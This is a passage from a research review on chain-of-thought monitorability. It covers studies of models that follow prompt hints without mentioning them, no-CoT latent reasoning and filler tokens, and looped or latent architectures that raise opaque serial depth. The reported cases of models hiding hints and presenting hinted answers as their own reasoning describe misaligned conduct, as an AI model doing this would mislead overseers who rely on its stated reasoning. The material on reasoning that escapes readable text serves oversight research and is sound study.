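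The probes predicted answers about social acceptability just as well, yet opposite arguments changed only 10–38% of those answers. How well a probe predicts an early answer is therefore a poor guide to how hard that answer is to change. The successful edits also replaced the entire chain, a much larger change than altering one sentence.

### Influences the chain never mentions

An editor can remove a bad reason from a chain of thought only if the reason appears there. To measure how often it does, researchers put a hint in the prompt, select the cases where the hint changed the answer, and count how many of those chains mention the hint.

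Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models would adopt an answer suggested in the prompt and then justify it without mentioning the suggestion. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models. Its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the kinds of hint, the rate was lowest for appeals to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%), followed by opinions expressed by the user (53.9%). Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

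These percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 chains: a search for set phrases, a similar search combined with language-model judges, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone. Their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and two of them agreed barely more than expected by chance on hints based on the user's opinion. The higher rates since 2025 may therefore partly reflect a change in scoring.

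The newest results come from Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They tested eleven models, including several closed ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on graduate-level science questions that each model could usually answer. The data surrounding each question included a simple hint that stated a wrong answer. The researchers measured how often a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the full reasoning may have included some of the missing acknowledgements.

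A complex hint revealed the wrong answer only if the model carried out a calculation, such as one in modular arithmetic. With these hints, the rate at which most models followed a hint without acknowledging it fell close to the no-hint level. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always wrote that it was doing so. This pattern fits the argument by Emmons and colleagues (2025) that a model has to write down any calculation too long for a single forward pass. Dhoot and colleagues note that the models may also have been less willing to follow a hint once they had to reason about it openly. A complex hint therefore leaves written working that an editor can change, whereas a simple one may leave none.

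Training also affects what a model does with a hint. Dhoot and colleagues compared successive training stages of OLMo-3, whose developers publish its intermediate versions. After training on example responses, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint gave a different one, and wrote that it would go with the hint. After the next stage, training on preferences between pairs of responses, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present that answer as its own.

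By swapping prompts and chains of thought, Zaman and Srivastava showed that an unmentioned hint can also affect the answer by influencing which arguments the model writes. Rewriting those arguments may then help, but the hint can still influence whatever the model writes next.

### An error that reasoning leaves uncorrected

A model can also misjudge evidence while reading it and carry that error through its reasoning. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate. One analyst supported a dissenting estimate with an impossible statistic, for example a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. An interval that narrow would require a sample in the millions.

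When researchers showed the models this claim on its own and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the fault in 95–100% of cases. They were much worse at spotting a subtler impossible figure in a marketing example. In the full thread, however, the fabricated figures persuaded the models in all three subject areas. Adding valid statistics to a description of the analyst's method made the models rely on the analyst more, and adding impossible ones had about 74% as much effect.

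Pradhan and Goley measured this reliance as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources),

which is 0 if the model sides with the others and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. In one thread, the others put retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's interval was suspiciously narrow, decided to give the analysis significant weight anyway, and estimated 52–55%. That is a reliance of 0.8 to 0.9.

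This happened in other chains too. On the retention example, Sonnet 4.5 questioned the statistic in 29% of its chains and still endorsed the analyst in 48% of those. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned it in 15% and endorsed the analyst in 65% of those.

To find the source of the error, the researchers trained probes on two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think, at the last token of the prompt. A probe could distinguish suitable methods from unsuitable ones, even in a subject area absent from its training data, with an AUC of 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo. A probe for whether the statistics were possible did hardly better than chance, although similar probes had worked when the model was given only the claim. After the chain of thought, the signal about the method was weaker and the signal about the statistics was still near chance.

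The models also gave the fabricated figures too much weight with reasoning switched off. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the misjudgement was present before reasoning began and that reasoning didn't correct it. They traced cause and effect inside the network only with the chain of thought skipped, so they limit their claim about the mechanism. What the network computes before reasoning is enough to produce the error, but a different process could sustain it during a long chain of thought.

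The models sometimes wrote a warning in the chain themselves and then trusted the analyst anyway, so inserting one may not solve the problem. Pradhan and Goley instead tried instructions in the prompt, including a checklist that named the exact statistical tests to perform. For Opus 4.5, the checklist reduced reliance on impossible statistics by 0.39, but it also reduced reliance on valid ones by 0.18. Some other models became no more sceptical of the fabricated figures.

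### Answers that form during the writing

Most of these experiments use questions that a model can answer, or misjudge, at first reading. The results differ on harder problems. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on both MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that take several steps.

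The researchers tried to predict the final answer at successive points in each chain, using three methods. A probe read the hidden states so far, the model was made to answer immediately, and a second language model read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, it indicated. On the recall questions, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, but the second model matched them only later. The model could already give its answer but kept writing as if it were still working it out. On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

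Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two rates was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions, where 0 means they rose together. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so the probe of that model's hidden states still improved somewhat faster than the text reader on hard questions.

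Just before a model writes the name of an option, its hidden state has to contain whatever is needed to produce that name. A researcher probing in the middle of a chain could mistake this for a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this with artificial puzzles that have several candidate answers. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them with written reasoning. At the end of the prompt, a probe identified the model's final answer 17.8% of the time, no better than guessing.

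The researchers then examined the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in chains that hadn't yet named the right one. A probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, but a second probe identified the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. The answer was still undetectable sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but one token before, the probe identified it 85.7% of the time. The earlier failures don't prove that the answer wasn't already represented in the model. Still, Llama-3.1-8B scored at chance on these puzzles when it had to answer directly and got 51.1% right with written reasoning, so the writing clearly helped it solve them.

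Han and colleagues found the reverse on MMLU, where Qwen3-8B's final answer was easier to read from its hidden states than the option it was about to mention. They changed the model, task and probe type together, so they can't say which change caused the reversal, but it fits Boppana and colleagues' results on recall questions. The complication also matters less for Cox and colleagues, whose probes read the end of the prompt, where the model was about to begin an explanation rather than name an option.

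If a model works out its answers to hard questions in the text, editing that text should change those answers more often than it changes answers to easy ones. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports this pattern for Gemma 2 9B. After one step was corrupted in a chain that had led to a correct answer, the model answered incorrectly in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Its ordinary accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

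The type of edit explained little of the difference. When the researchers altered numbers in the multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, the model went wrong 64.5% of the time, about 16 times as often as on school arithmetic. Some of the extra errors may be ones a weaker solver would make on any second attempt. But continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more of the inserted words than those that recovered, which suggests the edit contributed.

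How hard a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues compared versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters on the same recall questions. A probe could predict the largest model's final answer early in the chain. For the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. An edit that redirects a small model may therefore have little effect on a larger one that could answer the question before it began to write.

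## How much can a model work out without writing anything down?

Researchers can measure how much a model works out without writing anything down by making it answer immediately, in a no-chain-of-thought test. They switch off the model's written reasoning, or start its reply with "Answer:" so that the answer has to come next, and reject any reply that contains reasoning. The model then has to do all its work in hidden states while it reads the question and produces the answer. If each step of a question depends on the result of the previous step, the score roughly indicates how many dependent steps the model can do in its hidden states.

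### An intermediate fact that never appears in the text

One question from Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that reasons in writing would probably write "Tesla died at 86" first. An editor could change 86 to 79, and a model that followed the edit would answer "gold". A model that answers "radon" without writing any reasoning may have used the number 86 only in its hidden states, so the text contains no intermediate step for an editor to change.

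A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could guess the United States because she is American. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules out such shortcuts by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. The successes are good evidence of silent two-step reasoning, because the models could not have memorised the combination. The failures may be specific to facts taught by fine-tuning, which seem harder to combine than facts learned in the original training.

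Greenblatt therefore used facts that models had already learned and chained them in unusual ways. One three-step question asks for the motto of the US state whose order of admission to the union matches the atomic number of selenium. The model has to get from selenium to 34, from 34 to Kansas, and from Kansas to its motto. Always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%. Models did better when the prompt ended with filler, meaningless text such as a count from 1 to 300.

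| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with filler | Three steps | Three steps, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step ones. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini scores are a little less certain than the others. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly, and he thinks there is a small chance that some runs contained reasoning he couldn't see.

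Recalling facts from the weights seems to cause much of the difficulty. Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the material, so Claude Opus 4.5 only had to match entries between tables. It then completed two and three steps perfectly and four steps more than 75% of the time.

### Steps in sequence and steps side by side

In 2023, Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought, and proposed two test questions. To answer the first, a model must add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. It can look up 92 and 76 at the same time, in different parts of the network, and then add them. To answer the second, it must name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model has to add 76 and 6 before it can look up element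 82, which is lead.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered the uranium question correctly in all 128 attempts and the lead question in none. On larger sets of similar questions, it got 85.7% right when it only had to give a sum and 7.3% when it had to name the matching element. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and 36.0% on the same two sets. Both kinds of question require recalling two facts and adding them, so the extra step of using the sum to identify the element probably explains most of the drop.

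### What filler tokens add

*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reports that the early language models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better at problems when they first produced filler, which is unrelated text such as "a b c d e". In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use rows of dots to solve artificial problems, but only with training designed for the purpose.

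Later models benefit from filler in an ordinary prompt. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt gave models competition mathematics problems that they had to answer immediately. Adding a count from 1 to 300 after the problem raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Rows of ellipses, 300 words of mock Latin, and five repeats of the problem worked about as well. On randomly generated arithmetic, counting to 100 raised the same model's score from 46.8% to 58.7%. Claude 3 Opus was the oldest model with a measurable gain, while GPT-4.1, a newer model from OpenAI, gained nothing. Very long filler often made results worse.

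Filler tokens help because every token, even a meaningless one, gets its own hidden state at every layer. According to a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, the network can do calculations at the filler positions because these can attend to the question. The position that produces the answer can then read the results by attending to the keys and values stored at the filler positions.

Filler tokens, like any longer input, let an ordinary transformer do more computation in parallel but don't add sequential steps. They can't carry a result from a late layer back to the first one, as a written step can, because the experimenter chose them in advance.

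With enough positions, a network can calculate 12 × 7 + 15 × 4 + 9 × 8 by working out all three products in the same layers and then adding them. In ((12 × 7 − 15) × 4 − 9) × 8, each operation needs the result of the one before, so extra positions don't reduce the number of steps that must happen in sequence. *Preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift* measured how many arithmetic operations models could do silently, with no filler, before their accuracy fell to 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 managed about 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 about 3.8, and GPT-4.1 about 3.1. Claude models improved modestly when they first had to write out an irrelevant phrase up to 240 times.

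Filler still nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-step questions. A model may not make full use of its layers without filler. Extra positions could make recall of each fact more reliable or let the network process several candidates at once. Some calculations that look sequential can also be rearranged so that more of the work runs in parallel.

### Silent ability measured in minutes

Most real problems don't come divided into countable steps. Researchers therefore often measure difficulty by how long a problem would take a person. They fit a curve to the model's results, which can be written as

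p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human solving time and s controls how quickly success falls as problems get longer. The value h is the time horizon, the solving time at which the model succeeds half the time.

The human times are often estimates too. For his competition problems, Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical qualifier for AIME, an American contest for strong school students, would need. When Opus 4.5 itself had to answer immediately after five repeats of the problem, it got about half of the problems with estimated times of three to four minutes right.

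OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better. The model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, includes measurements by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On competition mathematics without a chain of thought, AISI estimated Astra's time horizon at 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that contamination may have inflated the estimate for Astra, since a model trained on some of the problems could recall the answers. AISI also had little time for testing.

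*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers 37 benchmarks, including mathematics, puzzles, programming and language. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which left too few hard problems to determine the curve. A fit to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave 9.2 minutes. The researchers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

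One commenter objected that the upper limit of an hour depends almost entirely on the imagined failures, and that Astra might plausibly solve about half of new tasks lasting two to four hours. This is a fair criticism of the upper limit, but not a reason to think the horizon is below the researchers' range. By the standard method, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, though the interval ran from under one minute to 62 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected horizons to exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

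A half-hour horizon doesn't mean that Astra can reliably do half an hour's work without writing anything down. In the fit that gave a horizon of 18.7 minutes, s was only about 0.55, so success fell slowly as problems got longer. The same curve reaches 80% success at 1.5 minutes. The horizon also varied greatly by task, from about 15 seconds on KenKen number puzzles to more than two hours on a test of spotting sabotage in an AI agent's actions.

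The time a person needs for a question also doesn't show how many dependent steps it takes. People may spend most of their time on arithmetic that a network can do in parallel, and questions that people answer quickly can need many dependent steps. In one newly written series, the first question asked models to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then give the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 30% of the time. Astra's accuracy fell to 70% when the question replaced "Belgrade" with "the capital farthest downstream on the Danube". It fell to 62% when the question also described the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and to 20% when it also described Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. Sol got at most 4% on these longer versions. Because the questions were new, memorisation can't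 easily explain Astra's lead, but its accuracy still dropped sharply on a puzzle that a person who knew the facts could solve in a couple of minutes.

### Counting steps with LatentMathBench

LatentMathBench tests long sequences of dependent steps with randomly generated programs. One program starts with a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3, then continues:

- b = b − d
- d = a + 1
- b = b − c
- c = d − b

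A person would work out 6, 9, 4 and 5, but the prompt contains none of these results. Each line ends with an unfinished comment such as "b is now ...", and after many lines the model must give only the final value of one variable. The comments provide filler positions where the network could compute each step as it processes the prompt.

Astra reached 50% success on programs about four times as long as those for GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and about seven times as long as those for GPT-4. The test's creator checked that none of the runs used reasoning tokens.

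Some programs with many steps but only one variable were easier than they looked, because Astra could sometimes use statistical regularities to predict the result without doing every step. Multiplication and whole-number division create these regularities because they produce some values more often than others. For example, dividing any whole number from 8 to 15 by 8 and dropping the remainder gives 1, so a model can get the next value right without knowing the exact number.

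The creator therefore built two new versions, one that only swaps values between variables and another that uses addition, subtraction and exclusive-or, an operation on the binary digits of two numbers. These operations can produce any value, which removes the most obvious shortcuts. All the models scored lower, but Astra still led by a factor of about three. Shortcuts may have contributed to its original lead, but they don't account for most of it. Since Astra reportedly runs some of its layers more than once, we can't tell from this result how much an ordinary transformer would gain from better training alone.

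### Training that removes the written steps

A developer can also train a model to stop writing steps it once needed. In Deng and colleagues' implicit chain of thought method, the model first learns from examples with full written working. The developer then removes the steps a few at a time, and the model learns to do the missing work in its hidden states.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can learn to solve a problem called k-parity without writing out the steps. The input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1. The answer is the product of k of them, and the model has to learn from examples which k values to multiply. Standard gradient-based training without intermediate steps to learn from does hardly better than guessing unless it uses an impractical number of examples or updates.

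Suppose that eight values count. The calculation can follow a knockout tournament, with four products of pairs in the first round, two in the second and one, the answer, in the third. Training then has three stages:

1. The examples show all seven products.
2. Zeros replace the four first-round products, so the examples show only three.
3. Zeros replace everything except the answer.

The finished network has three layers, each doing one round of the tournament, and gives the answer in a single forward pass. In general, log₂ k layers replace k − 1 written products. If the trainer removes a whole round at a time, training takes log₂ k stages instead of the k − 1 needed to remove products one at a time.

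The zeros act as filler. The hidden states at their positions hold products that the text no longer shows, and the network can compute all the products of one round at once. Extra positions can help in this way with a calculation that looks long when written out. The network still needs a layer for every round, so filler can't replace missing depth.

Huang and colleagues proved this for a simplified transformer. Its attention depends only on position, and they fixed several other parts by hand. The proof shows that a model may need written steps to learn a skill and then be able to use it without them. It doesn't establish that large models internalise their reasoning in ordinary training. An editor could change any of six intermediate products after the first stage, two after the second and none after the third, although the network still computes the same answer.

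### Why text edits lose reach

A model's ability to reason without writing steps down can grow even if nobody tries to remove those steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as a base model's perplexity falls. A base model is a language model before its later, more specialised training, and its perplexity measures how poorly it predicts text. Lowering perplexity is a basic aim of training, so ordinary efforts to improve models also reduce how much they need to write. OpenAI found that some architectural changes help too, but the effect of perplexity doesn't depend on them.

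draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence and found a strong correlation between base-model perplexity and the silent ability of the finished models. A correlation across models can't separate perplexity from everything else that improved at the same time. It does fit the broader trend in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

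As a simplified example, suppose a task takes 12 dependent steps and a model can do only one step before it has to write down the result. It must write 11 intermediate results before the answer, and an editor can change any of them. If the model can do four steps silently, it needs to write only two intermediate results, and the other nine may exist only in hidden states. The model may still write all 11, since many models explain more than they need to, but it could work out most of them without relying on the written versions.

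Silent reasoning weakens even an edit to the right line. If an editor changes Tesla's age at death to 79, a model that can silently get from Tesla to radon may still answer "radon" directly from the prompt, while a model that can't must rely mostly on the edited line.

Before editing a chain of thought, experimenters can check whether the model needs one by asking the same question without it. If the model already answers correctly, an unchanged answer after an edit is weak evidence of how much the model relies on its text in general. If the model succeeds only when it writes, experimenters can then replace its reasoning with filler of the same length. If it then fails, the content of the chain probably matters, and editing that content has a better chance of changing the answer. Even Astra still needs the content of its written reasoning for many problems. In OpenAI's tests, it could not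 hide its work on mathematics problems that took it 1,000 tokens or more to solve.

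## How do looped and latent architectures enlarge the hidden part of the reasoning?

An ordinary transformer can learn to do more unwritten reasoning in each forward pass, but its number of layers still limits how many dependent steps it can take before it outputs a token. Looped and latent architectures raise that limit. Counting layers is a poor way to compare these architectures, because engineers don't agree on what counts as one layer and a looped model uses the same layer several times.

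### The longest calculation without readable text

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a measure that avoids this problem. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a system can carry out without a readable intermediate step.

To calculate the depth, they break the network into simple operations that each take one or two numbers, such as adding, multiplying or taking the larger value. Suppose a tiny network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, so this layer has a depth of 2. Each unit in the second layer does four multiplications at the same time, adds the results and again replaces a negative result with zero. The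 addition takes two rounds, one to add two pairs at once and one to add their sums, so this layer has a depth of 4. The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition, which brings the total depth to 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Different sequences of operations can compute the same function, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the depth of the shallowest one of reasonable size. The size limit excludes huge lookup tables, which would make any calculation look shallow. Finding the shallowest sequence is usually impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds on the depth.

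A language model's opaque serial depth is measured only along the paths between points marked as readable. If every written token is readable, an ordinary transformer's opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass, even if it writes 10,000 tokens before answering. The whole calculation can be very deep, but each forward pass ends in a token that someone could edit.

### Which steps count as readable

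The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. To decide whether a point is readable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the point alone. They also suggest looking at how the model was trained, since a model that learned to use tokens by imitating human writing probably uses them in their ordinary sense.

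*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns the argument about training into explicit rules. A step counts as readable if it meets three conditions. First, the model initially learned to produce the step's output by imitating material that people understand, which can include code and images. Second, the developers have not added new kinds of output or changed the model so that its tokens encode some other kind of data. Third, training does not send gradients, the signals used to adjust a network, back through the step. If gradients pass through an intermediate state, training can reshape that state into whatever suits the next calculation, whether or not a person could understand it.

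These rules exclude some outputs that look editable. In a method called abstract chain of thought, a model reasons in extra tokens that have no human meaning. An experimenter could swap one token for another but wouldn't know what belief the swap should inject. The rules also exclude a system that translates its hidden states into English and back between steps, if the developers trained the translation mainly to preserve the vectors. Its sentences might read well but still work as an arbitrary code.

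In other respects the rules are lenient, and they count a chain of thought as readable even if ordinary training has garbled it. Sheffield and colleagues accepted this so that developers could calculate the depth from a model's design before training it. A low depth therefore means that long calculations have to pass through tokens, but an editor may not understand those tokens.

A low opaque serial depth also doesn't determine how much of that depth a model uses. Implicit chain of thought, for example, trains a model to do several steps in one forward pass that it used to write out, but the model's opaque serial depth stays the same.

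### Putting numbers on the designs

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

D ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (how many numbers each hidden state contains) and S is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.

The logarithms appear because adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. Each layer contains four successive sums over roughly d numbers and one over the S positions that attention covers. The 17 includes 7 for summing over the 128 numbers in a typical attention head, 2 because the feed-forward part is usually four times as wide as the hidden state, and 8 for smaller operations.

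Suppose a model has 64 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the hidden size and text length are 13 and 17, so each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the whole model has a depth of 64 × 86 = 5,504. Doubling the hidden size would add only 256 and doubling the text length would add 64, far less than running the same layers again.

| Design based on this model | Layers run between readable tokens | Approximate opaque serial depth |
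|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 64 | 5,504 |
| 16 of the 64 layers run four times | 112 | 9,632 |
| All 64 layers run four times | 256 | 22,016 |
| 1,000 latent steps | 64,000 | 5,504,000 |

No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by this method, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Four loops of the whole stack would exceed the open models' maximum but stay within the limit they expect for closed models. A thousand latent steps would give a depth more than 300 times the open models' maximum.

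Depth has grown slowly in ordinary models. Redwood Research estimates that it increases with roughly the eighth root of training compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, depth grows by about 22% a year and doubles every three to four years. A developer who runs a model's whole stack of layers twice doubles its effective depth at once.

Depth figures from different methods are not comparable. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of at most 4,490, while Redwood Research calculated 1,954 because its rules allow more operations to merge into one. The measure can also count steps that have little to do with reasoning. About 12,200 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's measured depth comes from a repeated normalisation routine that handles just 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. Errors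 of that size matter when comparing two ordinary models, but not when a new design multiplies the depth by a thousand.

### Looped transformers

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka uses Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model with 22 transformer blocks (most papers call them layers), to explain looped transformers. The text goes through all 22 blocks, and the resulting hidden states then go through the same 22 again. The model does as much sequential work as one with 44 blocks but stores the weights of only 22.

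In the earlier pen problem, a 30-layer model that had computed 102 in layer 20 had to write the number down before its lower layers could use it. If the model runs its layers twice, layer 1 can use the result on the second pass without the model writing anything first.

Other models use more loops. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 blocks four times, for 192 block applications per token. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter research model, loops only its middle section. Its opening layers turn the text into vectors. The middle section starts from a random state and refines it repeatedly, receiving those vectors again on each loop. The closing layers then turn the result into a token. Huginn averaged 32 loops in training and can run 64.

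A looped model may write out fewer intermediate results, but it still writes a chain of thought and reads it back. An editor can change any token in that chain, and the network will then recompute its loops from that point on, but there is no text to edit between loops.

Ouro offers a partial substitute. A learned gate decides which of its four passes supplies the output, so each pass must produce something the output layer can turn into a token. A researcher could decode a provisional token after every pass and see where later passes changed it. However, one token per pass reveals much less than a written sentence, and changing the decoded token would not change the hidden state behind it.

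### Continuous thoughts

Coconut, a method Meta published in 2024, replaces the words in the intermediate steps with hidden states. The model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of converting it into a token. It repeats this for several latent steps, then returns to text for the answer.

Each latent step is a full forward pass, and the model writes no readable token between steps. The opaque serial depth is therefore the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of latent steps. An editor can change the question before the latent steps or the answer text after them, but has no text to edit in between.

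Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the continuous thoughts might be readable, for example by finding the words that each vector most resembles. Under Redwood's rules, the thoughts don't qualify as readable, because they can take values that match no token and because training sends gradients through them. If researchers learned to translate them reliably, this objection would matter much less in practice. Until then, an experimenter has to intervene on the vectors directly.

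### Words and hidden states side by side

A newer design keeps the text and adds a hidden route beside it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, published it in August 2026. An ordinary transformer discards its top-layer hidden state once it has chosen a token. Their model does the following at each step:

1. It chooses a token from the top-layer hidden state, as usual.
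2. It combines that token with the hidden state it came from.
3. It feeds the combination into the first layer as the next input.

The combination is

input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e),

where h is the hidden state, e is the vector for the chosen token, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The hidden state thus supplies the content, while the token controls how much of each part gets through.

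A hidden state can carry far more information than a written token. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, one token can convey at most 17 bits. A hidden state of 8,192 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for 131,072 bits. The model won't use all of that space, but it no longer has to reduce an unfinished step of reasoning to a single token.

Training was the main obstacle, because each input depends on the previous position's hidden state, and processing a long text one position at a time would be very slow. Wang and colleagues instead run the whole text through the network normally, shift the resulting hidden states one position to the right, combine them with the tokens and run everything through again. In one tested schedule, 75% of training batches used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three. The feedback stayed stable for hundreds of generated tokens with the three-pass batches,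 but without them it became unstable when it ran for longer than in training.

Wang and colleagues write that their design adds no asymptotic depth when the model generates text, whereas Sheffield and colleagues list it among the designs with very high opaque serial depth. Both are correct, because the first measure includes paths through written tokens and the second counts only paths that avoid them. In any transformer, 1,000 written tokens allow a calculation 1,000 forward passes deep, and hidden feedback doesn't change that total. In an ordinary transformer, the calculation has to go through a token after every pass, but in the full-bandwidth version it can continue through the hidden states for the entire length of the text. For the 64-layer example, the total depth stays at about 5.5 million, while the depth that can avoid the text rises from 5,504 to nearly that total.

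An editor can still change the chain of thought, but the edit no longer replaces everything the model carried forward. Suppose an editor changes 102 to 112 after "17 × 6 =". The hidden state at the equals sign, from which the model produced 102, comes before the edit and so stays the same. According to the equation, the next input combines that state with the token for 112. The original result can then persist alongside the false one, which may make the original easier for the model to recover.

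An experimenter could remove the old hidden state by giving the edited chain back to the model as part of the prompt, which the model can read as plain tokens without hidden feedback. But this would also remove everything else the model had carried forward in vectors, and the answer might change for that reason alone. Comparing the result with a restart from an unedited copy would show how much of the change came from the edit.

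### When loops share their stored keys and values

Limiting the number of loops per token normally limits the opaque serial depth of the whole run. In a standard looped transformer, each loop stores its own keys and values, and reads only those that earlier tokens stored in the same loop. A result computed in loop 4 for one token therefore can't enter loop 1 for the next.

Storing keys and values for every loop takes a lot of memory, and a developer might save some by letting loops share storage. Suppose a model runs four loops but keeps only two slots per token. Loops 1 and 3 use slot A, and loops 2 and 4 use slot B, so loop 3 overwrites what loop 1 left in slot A. When the model starts loop 1 on the next token, it reads the previous token's loop 3 result from slot A. It can develop that result for two more loops and store the new version in slot A for the following token.

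Each token then extends the hidden calculation by about two loops. After 1,000 tokens, the calculation could be about 2,000 loops deep, although no token went through more than four. The model still has to write tokens, because each one provides another round of processing, but the words could be filler. Information no longer has to pass through the chain of thought to return from later layers to earlier ones.

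Sheffield and colleagues accept this argument. They note that the paper that introduced Huginn also proposed sharing storage across depths, and that the opaque serial depth of such a model would grow in proportion to the number of tokens. A trained model might not learn to use this path, even though the design permits it. Sharing storage may also reduce quality. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers tried sharing it between their two passes, which halved the memory needed, but the model performed worse and they released the version with separate storage.

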